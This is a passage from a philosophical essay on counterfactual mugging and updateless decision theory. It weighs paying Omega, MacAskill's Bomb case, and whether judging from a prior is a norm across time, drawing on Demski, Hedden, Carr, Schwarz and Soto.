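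Leong took this to show that agents should evaluate policies and not individual acts. One reader objected that an ordinary updateful agent can pay too, because the prize arrives in the actual world. After conditioning on tails, the agent may still not know whether Omega predicted that it would have paid on heads. Its choice on tails is evidence about that prediction, since it would probably have reasoned the same way on heads. If paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by c, it is worth 10,000c − 100 dollars more than refusing, which is positive when c is above 0.01. A follower of EDT therefore pays in this case but still refuses in the mugging, where a favourable prediction earns nothing on tails.

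The reader compared the case to a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose rooms have different-coloured walls. Like the wall colours, the coin result gives no reason to choose differently. Leong accepted the point and suggested charging $200 on tails but still $100 on heads, so that a consistent agent might pay on one result and refuse on the other. But this only raises the threshold for c to 0.02, so a weak correlation would still be enough.

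If the agent sees no correlation between its two choices, however, paying on tails doesn't affect what it receives on tails. It affects only what the agent would have received on heads, as in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. Leong's case then amounts to two muggings that mirror each other, and an agent that refuses both gets nothing when it could have had $9,900 for certain.

Such an agent can't avoid this outcome just by choosing a policy. If it ranks policies after seeing how the coin landed, it refuses either way. After tails, the best policy is to pay only on heads, which is worth $10,000 on tails. After heads, the best policy is to pay only on tails. An agent that ranks policies by its prior chooses to pay on both heads and tails, provided the prior gives each a probability above 1 in 101.

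In this version, the refuser does worse whichever way the coin lands, which supports choosing from a prior. A refuser could compare itself to a player in a prisoner's dilemma who loses because the other player defects. But the other player here is the agent itself, as it would have been had the coin landed the other way, so the comparison is a weaker defense of refusing. Most agents will also see some correlation between their two choices, which gives them a reason to pay that doesn't involve the prior. Leong grants that someone who pays in this case isn't committed to paying in the original mugging.

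### Decision problems as tests

Demski defends the use of averages by treating a decision problem as a test that can be run on any decision procedure. The test applies the procedure at one or more *decision-points* and produces a history of what happened. Demski uses this term for a single moment at which an agent has certain beliefs, values and available acts. Philosophers often describe a decision problem as just one such moment, but he thinks that isn't enough for comparing theories. On his account, a procedure is good if it gets high expected utility across a wide range of tests.

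One reason for this approach is that some problems require some agents to have false beliefs about their situation. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking does no harm. A follower of CDT who enjoys smoking will smoke with or without the lesion. If she knows this, she can't treat her smoking as evidence of the lesion, even if it is evidence in most people. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent false beliefs about its situation and then blame its decision theory for the outcome.

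A fair test therefore has to be calibrated, which means that the agent's probabilities match the real ones. Demski offers two definitions. Under *observation-calibration*, the procedure receives an observation each time the test consults it, and the agent's probabilities must be the true ones given that observation. The observation may be one that Omega only imagines. In the mugging, the test consults the procedure on tails, when Omega asks for the money, and on heads, when Omega predicts what the agent would do on tails. Both times the agent observes tails and is certain of tails, which counts as calibrated because the probability of tails given tails is one. On this test the payer averages $4,950 and the refuser $0, so the payer has the better procedure.

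Under *subjective-state-calibration*, the agent's confidence in a belief must match how often that belief is true across all the occasions in the test when an agent in that state is consulted. Half of those occasions come after heads, while Omega is making its prediction, so an agent that is certain of tails will be wrong half the time. A calibrated agent must therefore allow that it might be imaginary, and an updateful one can then pay, for the reason given in the simulation defence. This standard suits updateful theories because it excludes Nesov's version of the case, in which the agent is certain of tails and should refuse according to an updateful theory.

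Demski prefers observation-calibration because it seems to allow more decision problems, although he isn't sure that it does. He also counts it as a disadvantage of the other definition that it requires a view about how agents should reason from the fact that they exist. He concludes that people who accept observation-calibration and judge procedures by their average performance should accept that it is better to pay.

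The refuser will object to that second condition. A tester could equally score procedures only on the runs in which the coin actually landed tails, and paying would then score −$100. Demski's account makes clear which average the argument is about, but an agent that knows it is in a tails run still needs a reason to act on that average.

He also admits that his approach has a drawback for updateless theories. The test doesn't specify which prior the procedure should use, so an updateless agent has to supply one, and no single prior is best for every test. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present state. David Lewis would have had a further objection, since he thought decision theory should also advise people who aren't fully rational and don't know themselves well. Someone who is certain that the coin landed tails can still ask what to do, even if no well-calibrated test would have made her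 certain.

### MacAskill's bomb

If a good average is enough to make an act rational, it should be enough even when the act is disastrous for the person who performs it. MacAskill tests this with Bomb, the case that Schmied adapted. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. The right-hand box is empty, and she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her and put a bomb in the left-hand box only if it predicted that she would take the right-hand one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it had predicted "right" and so had put the bomb on the left. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

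Judged from the prior, her best policy is to take the left-hand box even if she sees a bomb in it. A person with that policy finds a bomb only when the predictor has made a mistake. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy costs her 10⁻²⁴ × $10 million, or 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, on average. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand policy has the higher ex ante value unless she values her life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars.

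MacAskill thinks it is absurd to tell her to burn to death to save $100. That advice violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. He adds that a similar principle would cover people who are only nearly certain. Schwarz similarly calls FDT's advice in cases like Transparent Newcomb insane.

Several essays defend FDT against this charge, including *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. Defenders stress that the predictor's simulation and the person's choice both depend on her decision procedure, so someone who would take the left-hand box almost never finds a bomb in it. One defender compares the case to a lottery ticket that costs $100 and has one chance in a trillion trillion of winning $1 million. Nobody should buy it, even if, unknown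 to the buyer, it is the winning ticket. But a buyer who could see that the ticket would win should buy it, and the person in MacAskill's case can see the bomb.

Another reader, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's essay, compares the woman choosing between the boxes to a gambler who complains about a sensible bet after losing it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. But the gambler has already placed his bet, while she hasn't taken a box yet and can still save her life for $100.

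Some replies point out that MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated person saw a bomb. If she saw an empty left-hand box, the predictor never tested what the real person would do on seeing a bomb. The best policy is then to take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left-hand one holds a bomb, so an updateless agent survives. The conflict arises only if the simulated person saw a bomb too.

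It is also hard to believe that a predictor could be this accurate. Suppose her prior includes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor is right only 99% of the time. A policy of taking the left-hand box then gives her about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which costs $100 on average if she values her life at $10 million. If she had slightly more doubt, an updateless agent in her position would take the right-hand box. This may partly explain why taking the left-hand box seems so foolish, though MacAskill can stipulate that she has no such doubts.

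Demski accepts that she should take the left-hand box. He points out that the story includes other ways things could have gone, and he thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. Once the test includes everyone the predictor examines, people who would take the left-hand box do better on average. He gives the same argument for paying Omega, and someone who rejects it in one case has no obvious reason to accept it in the other.

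To compare the two cases, let p be the prior probability that an agent with a given policy ends up in the bad situation. Let C be what following the policy costs the agent there, and let G be what the policy gains it otherwise. The policy has the higher ex ante value when

(1 − p) × G > p × C

In the mugging, p is one half, C is $100 and G is $10,000. In Bomb, p is 10⁻²⁴, C is roughly the value of the person's life and G is $100. The same inequality favours paying Omega and taking the left-hand box, which contains the bomb. Anyone who pays because paying belongs to the policy with the highest average payoff should therefore take the left-hand box too, and anyone who refuses because of Guaranteed Payoffs should take the right-hand one. If taking the bomb is clearly wrong, a higher average payoff isn't enough to justify paying Omega.

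Leong has suggested a mugging at even odds that is nearly as hard to accept as the strange result in Bomb, which makes it harder for a defender of paying to blame that result on Bomb's tiny probability. Omega asks the agent to give up a hand if a coin lands tails, and would have saved the agent's life if it had landed heads. Many people who would hand over $100 would hesitate here, even if they would have gladly accepted the deal before the toss.

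Agents that pay Omega for other reasons don't have to take the bomb. An agent that values a dollar in an unrealized branch at five cents has a good reason to pay Omega, but not to give up a life worth $10 million for $100 in another branch. To have a good reason for that trade, it would have to value money in the other branch about 100,000 times as highly as money in its own.

The same is true of an agent that pays because it may be Omega's simulation. Suppose it cares about the real person, and the predictor's simulation sees a bomb. If the agent expects to take the right-hand box, the real person will almost always see a bomb too, so the agent has about an even chance of being real and shouldn't risk its life to save $100. If it expects to take the left-hand box, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so an agent that sees one is almost certainly the simulation, and taking that box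 looks safe. Each choice is reasonable for an agent that expects to make it, so the agent can consistently pay Omega and take the right-hand box.

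## Whether judging from a prior is a norm across time

An updateless agent ranks policies by its prior, so the case for paying Omega requires a prior that gives heads a decent chance. If the prior is what the agent once believed, the agent's past helps determine what it should do now. But the prior could instead be a standard for weighing evidence that the agent can apply today, in which case its past may not matter. Definitions of updateless choice often leave this open. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), for instance, defines an updateless agent as one that follows the policy that is best "with respect to some prior".

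### The same present and different pasts

Suppose Omega doesn't tell people how its coin is weighted. Last year Ada and Ben each examined the coin. Ada concluded that its chance of landing heads was 1 in 2, and Ben concluded that it was 1 in 1,000. They have since forgotten the coin and everything they thought about it, and their mental states are now identical. Omega tells each of them that the coin landed tails, explains the usual deal and asks for $100.

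Paying has positive expected value only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101. At Ada's old probability of one half, paying was worth $4,950. At Ben's old probability of 0.001, it was worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90. So if the prior is the credence an agent once held, Ada should pay and Ben should refuse. Nothing in their present states explains this difference, so the norm of judging from that prior is diachronic.

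Now suppose the prior is the probability of heads that Ada's and Ben's present evidence supports when they set aside the result of the toss. They have the same evidence, so they get the same prior. If all they know about the coin is that it has two sides, the prior is presumably one half, and both should pay. If they have reason to think that Omega's coins almost always land tails, it might be 1/1,000, and both should refuse. Either way, the norm is synchronic, because it never requires them to act differently from each other.

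A synchronic norm can even refer to the past. For agents who don't know their initial beliefs, Meacham's formula averages over what they now think those beliefs might have been. If Ada and Ben each think it equally likely that they started at 1/2 or at 1/1,000, paying is worth about $2,430 to both.

| What the prior is | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The credence the agent once held | Pay | Refuse |
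| What the present evidence supports without the result (here, one half) | Pay | Pay |
| An average over what the agent thinks it once believed | Pay | Pay |

Forgetting makes the example easier to imagine, but a simple Bayesian model doesn't need it. Conditioning on tails sets the probability of heads to zero, whatever it was before. So even if Ada and Ben gave heads different probabilities, they will have identical probabilities after learning that the coin landed tails, provided their probabilities conditional on tails were the same. An agent therefore can't recover its prior from its posterior alone, and needs a record of the prior or another way to work it out.

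Demski has suggested keeping the prior in the agent's state alongside the posterior. If Ada and Ben had such records, their present states would differ, and a synchronic norm could require Ada to pay and Ben to refuse. Their priors would come from the past, but the norm would depend only on the present records of them. Without those records, it could not require different choices from Ada and Ben.

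### "Before" as less information

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys what philosophers have meant by an ur-prior, the function that a person combines with her total evidence to get her credences. Some mean her initial credences, which belong to a particular time. Others mean the credences she should have if she had no evidence. Still others mean her evidential standards, her view of what any body of evidence would support. An ur-prior could also be any function that plays the right role in connecting her credences over time, in which case it again depends on her history. Ada's and Ben's present credences fit a prior of one half and a prior of 1/1,000 equally well, so only their past credences could determine which prior each of them has.

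If the prior is a standard, judging from "before" the evidence means leaving that evidence out, which has little to do with time. A juror might hear a confession on the first morning of a trial, only for the judge to rule it inadmissible the next day. She then has to judge how likely the defendant's guilt is on the rest of the evidence, and she can do this even though she never had that evidence without the confession. Similarly, an agent that learned about the deal and the result of the toss together can ask how likely heads was apart from that result. Even an agent that Omega built after the toss could ask this.

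But the juror has a reason to set the confession aside, because the law requires it, perhaps to discourage the police from forcing people to confess. No such law applies to the agent facing Omega. It can work out what it would have thought without the result, but it still needs a reason to act on that.

The evidential reading does handle mistakes better. Meacham considers someone who updates incorrectly on one piece of evidence and then receives another. She carries the mistake forward if she conditions her latest credences on the new evidence, but corrects it if she conditions her ur-prior on everything she has learned. The same problem arises for Ben if he misread his measurements last year and they really supported one half. If the norm depends on his past credence, he should keep his $100 because of an error he no longer remembers making. If he had made the opposite mistake, he would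 have to pay $100 for a deal that his evidence never favoured.

It is hard to see why an old mistake should affect what Ben ought to do now. Someone who wants to keep the historical reading could use the credence Ben *should* have had last year. That would correct for his errors, but not for differences in what he and Ada had learned about the coin and then forgotten. The norm could still require different choices of them because of those differences, so it would still be diachronic.

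### A prior for the time-slice theorist

Hedden's own theory of belief includes a prior of the evidential kind. He replaces Conditionalization with a rule he calls Synchronic Conditionalization. Let P be the uniquely rational prior, which represents how plausible each proposition is before any evidence. Someone whose total evidence is now E should have a credence of

P(H | E)

in every proposition H. The rule doesn't mention her earlier credences. If she only ever gains evidence, following it at each moment will change her beliefs just as Conditionalization would. The two rules come apart when she loses evidence. Someone who no longer remembers eating cereal this morning should become less sure that she did, whereas Conditionalization would have her stay certain.

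Hedden thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs, so he needs the rational prior to be unique. He admits that attempts to pick out this prior with a few formal principles have failed, but he thinks that less formal requirements, such as favouring simple and explanatory hypotheses, could still single it out. Updateless choice needs a definite prior too. If one half and 1/1,000 were both reasonable priors for a coin that Ada knows little about, whether she pays could depend on which she picked that morning. Using her own present standards avoids this if they are definite enough to give a number.

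Hedden argues that stable beliefs are a by-product of following a synchronic rule at each moment. Something similar would be true of choices, since an agent that always ranks policies by the same P will do on tails what it would have planned to do before the toss. Its choices are consistent over time, but no norm requires them to be. Someone could therefore accept all of Hedden's arguments against diachronic norms and still be updateless.

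Hedden's rule gives the agent no reason to judge the choice from her prior, P. The rule only specifies which credences she should have given her evidence, E. That evidence includes the result of the toss, so P(heads | E) is zero and paying has an expected value of −$100. P also gives heads a probability of one half on a smaller body of evidence that leaves out the result, but that isn't a reason to act as if she had only that evidence.

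DiGiovanni's objection, that paying is the best policy only from a perspective the agent no longer has, therefore applies to this prior too. The evidential reading makes the objection harder to answer in one way. An earlier self who gave heads an even chance might have wanted the agent to pay, and perhaps the agent could owe that self some loyalty, but P need never have been anyone's actual credences. If the prior doesn't depend on the agent's past, the defender avoids the objection to norms across time but loses any support the earlier self provided.

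Hedden also mentions a weaker rule, which lets people abandon their credences but forbids them ever to plan or be disposed to do so. A parallel rule for choice would forbid an agent to plan, before the toss, to refuse to pay. Refusing in the end would not itself break the rule, and the rule would not apply to an agent that first heard of Omega after the toss.

### Carr on discarded evidence

The historical reading would be hard to defend if all norms of rationality were synchronic. Jennifer Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, argues that some apply across time. She defends diachronic evidentialism, the principle that people should change their beliefs only by updating on new evidence.

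In one of Carr's examples, a man with strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He then involuntarily loses all memory of the study and is as confident as before. His beliefs at each moment may fit the evidence he still has, so a purely synchronic theory can't explain what went wrong. In another example, a woman's beliefs change at random every minute. When asked where she is from, she answers Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at each moment, but she seems to be doing worse than someone with more stable beliefs.

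An obvious reply is that neither of them can help it. Carr answers that someone who can't stop believing contradictions isn't ideally rational either. She compares norms of belief to traffic laws. A driver with a speeding ticket has already failed to be perfectly law-abiding, but should still pay it. Similarly, someone who can't keep her beliefs coherent over time should at least keep them coherent now.

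This is a good argument against the view that the past can never matter to rationality. By Carr's standard, Ada and Ben both fell short of the ideal when they forgot about the coin. But it doesn't follow that one of them should pay Omega, since Carr thinks norms of epistemic rationality apply to beliefs and not to acts. She discusses a device that would let someone replace their credences on a topic with those of a better-informed person. Epistemic norms don't require anyone to use the device, even if it would probably make their beliefs more accurate. If they did, they would also require people to experiment constantly and read all of Wikipedia. Norms that don't require people to improve their own beliefs by pressing a button are unlikely to require them to pay Omega $100.

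If Carr's principle favours either side, it favours the refuser. The agent has learned that the coin landed tails and should go on believing it. An updateless agent can believe this and still give heads and tails equal weight when choosing a policy. But then those weights are not beliefs, so a norm about beliefs can't justify them.

### Schwarz on beliefs that outrun the evidence

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that norms on belief change can conflict with the demand to proportion belief to present evidence. One of his cases involves a machine that divides a person into exact copies. A woman and her friend Pedro go to sleep, and someone tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. The machine turns Pedro into 99 copies if the coin lands heads, and the woman into 99 copies if it lands tails. Each of the 100 people then wakes up alone in an identical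 room.

The woman wakes up and can tell that she isn't a Pedro. On heads, only one room in 100 contains someone who isn't a Pedro, while on tails 99 do. Heads was 99 times as likely to begin with, but her evidence is 99 times as likely on tails:

0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99

Her present evidence therefore supports heads and tails equally. But she was 99% confident of heads when she fell asleep, and she has since learned nothing she would have thought relevant. Schwarz says she should still be 99% confident. He appeals to a principle of conservatism, which, roughly, forbids revising a belief in response to information one had rationally considered irrelevant to it.

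Schwarz thinks that Hedden's worry about inaccessible pasts rests on a misunderstanding. Diachronic norms govern how one state of belief turns into another. They don't require the woman to look for her old credences when she wakes up and adopt them, so she doesn't need access to the earlier state. Schwarz also asks the reader to imagine a creature made by stitching together one-second segments of different rational people in random order. If the only norms were synchronic, this creature would be rational at every moment, but he doubts that anyone would recognize it as an agent.

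A defender of the historical reading can't easily use the same reply for Ada and Ben. A belief can develop from an earlier one without anyone deciding that it should. But Ada has to decide whether to hand over $100, and she can't weigh a past credence that has left no trace.

Conservatism doesn't require anyone to ignore the coin either, because an agent that hears about the deal in advance regards a report of tails as highly relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Conservatism may still affect what people should do by changing what they believe. In a second case, Schwarz imagines someone who builds a duplicate of her own brain in a vat and switches it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does, but Schwarz thinks the builder should remain confident that she is the original.

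This counts against paying Omega on the grounds that one might be its simulation. Suppose an agent hears about the deal on Monday and seems to see tails on Tuesday. If it goes only by its present evidence, it might give even odds to being the simulation, and would then pay. A conservative agent was sure on Monday that it was real and has learned nothing that it expected to count against this, so by a diachronic norm on belief it should remain sure. It should then keep its money if its credence in being the simulation is below 1/101. This assumes that the simulation isn't a continuation of the agent; Schwarz makes the same assumption about the brain in the vat.

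### Which prior to use

On the evidential reading, the agent still needs a prior probability. One half seems safe for Nesov's fair coin, but the agent's prior also includes the chance of having met other beings, such as No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is the better policy only when p is below about 0.33.

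To get the full $4,950, the agent has to set aside the result of the toss but not the meeting with Omega. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* missed this option and thought the agent could only set aside both or neither.

The historical reading can sometimes justify drawing the line there. An agent that heard about Omega on Monday and about the toss on Tuesday could use its Monday credences. Nesov's agent learned both together, so it never had credences that reflected the news about Omega but not the toss. On the evidential reading, the order in which an agent learns things doesn't matter, so the line needs some other justification.

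If the agent sets aside both pieces of news, it has to decide how likely No-mega was. If it treats Omega and No-mega as equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475. Readers also proposed a reversed No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who *would* have paid Omega. If the two No-megas are equally likely, their rewards cancel, and paying is the better policy again. A defender could add that people tend to reward those who keep to good deals, so beings who reward payers might be more likely than beings who punish them. That is plausible, but the right response to Omega then depends on a guess about which other beings the agent might have met.

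The guess may not even produce a single number. Hedden suggests that where nothing settles how to weigh simplicity against explanatory power, a rational person should have a set of priors instead of choosing one. Suppose her priors put p anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Paying is ahead by $3,455 at 0.1, and refusing is ahead by $4,020 at 0.6, so the set doesn't settle whether she should pay. But once she conditions on meeting Omega and seeing tails, paying loses $100 on every prior in the set.

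The refuser can therefore ignore No-mega, which is an advantage. Demski admits that updateless agents have to supply their own prior, but thinks this is a small burden for idealized Bayesian agents, which already have one. The burden seems greater for people, who don't start with a prior.

### Fixing a prior too early

Someone could avoid part of this difficulty by choosing a prior and keeping it. A reader of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a person who isn't yet sure that updateless choice is right. She resolves that if she is ever convinced, she will adopt it using today's prior instead of the one she has by then. As long as she remembers the resolution or keeps a record of it, a synchronic norm can take it into account. If she forgets it and has no record, only a diachronic norm could still require her to use the old prior.

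Martín Soto argues that fixing a prior early is dangerous. An updateless agent's prior determines in advance which observations its actions will depend on, and if the prior is poorly informed, they may depend on the wrong ones.

Soto's main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who expects most opponents to give way may commit to driving straight before thinking further. Learning more might reveal that the other driver has also committed, and a driver who swerves in response is easy to exploit. But if both drivers reason like this, they crash. Soto doubts that any rule can tell agents which information to use regardless of what they believe, because an agent would have to pick the rule from a prior too.

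The mugging doesn't show how bad this could be, because paying Omega costs only $100. But the agent pays because it follows a general rule, and that rule could also commit it to a crash.

### Changing the prior when new possibilities come to mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a less rigid kind of agent. When this agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered, it works out what prior it should have had when it went updateless ("time 0") if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best by that revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. This differs from conditioning on evidence because the agent assigns probabilities to possibilities that its old prior left out.

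The essay illustrates this with a game of chicken against a predictor who moves first. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the driver, giving way is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. She first assumes that every predictor will respond sensibly to what it foresees. She therefore plans to drive straight whatever it does, expecting it to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor drive straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be "crazy" and never swerve. If c is the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to crazy predictors, her plan was worth

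(1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c

while a plan to give way was worth −1. She should stick to her plan only if c is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she thinks c should have been one half, she gives way and avoids the crash. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new possibility and drive straight.

A sensible predictor can take advantage of her open mind by driving straight, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and give way. The essay accepts this result because giving way is still her best policy by the prior she now thinks she should have had. One reader objected that agents would then compete to make each other consider convenient possibilities. Similarly, someone could talk an open-minded agent out of paying Omega just by describing No-mega, if the agent decides that its prior should have made p greater than 0.33. The agent would then refuse even though it knows it has met Omega.

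Whether such revision reintroduces a norm across time depends partly on what "time 0" means. If it is the actual moment at which an agent became updateless, then what the agent should do depends on its history. Suppose one agent became updateless just before hearing that the coin landed tails, another did so just after, and neither remembers which it did. The first should pay and the second should refuse, although their present states are the same. But if "time 0" only marks which information to set aside, both should do the same thing.

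Whether judging from a prior is a norm across time also depends on how the new prior is related to the old one. Under a rule called reverse Bayesianism, someone who thinks of a new possibility should keep the ratios between her probabilities for the old ones. This rule is diachronic because Ada, whose old odds of heads to tails were 1 to 1, and Ben, whose odds were 1 to 999, would each have to carry those odds forward after hearing of No-mega. Critics point out that a new possibility can be relevant to how likely the old ones are relative to each other. The essay leans towards a different approach, in which an agent has principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities and applies them again whenever the set grows. An agent that uses its present principles doesn't need to know what its old prior was, so this kind of revision can be synchronic.

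But then the agent's choices at different times may conflict. It could plan on Monday to pay Omega, hear about No-mega on Tuesday and refuse on Wednesday, each time following the policy that is best by its prior that day. Updateless choice was appealing partly because it would prevent such conflicts between an agent's earlier and later selves. To rule them out, the agent would have to keep Monday's prior on Wednesday because it had that prior on Monday, and that requirement would be a norm across time.
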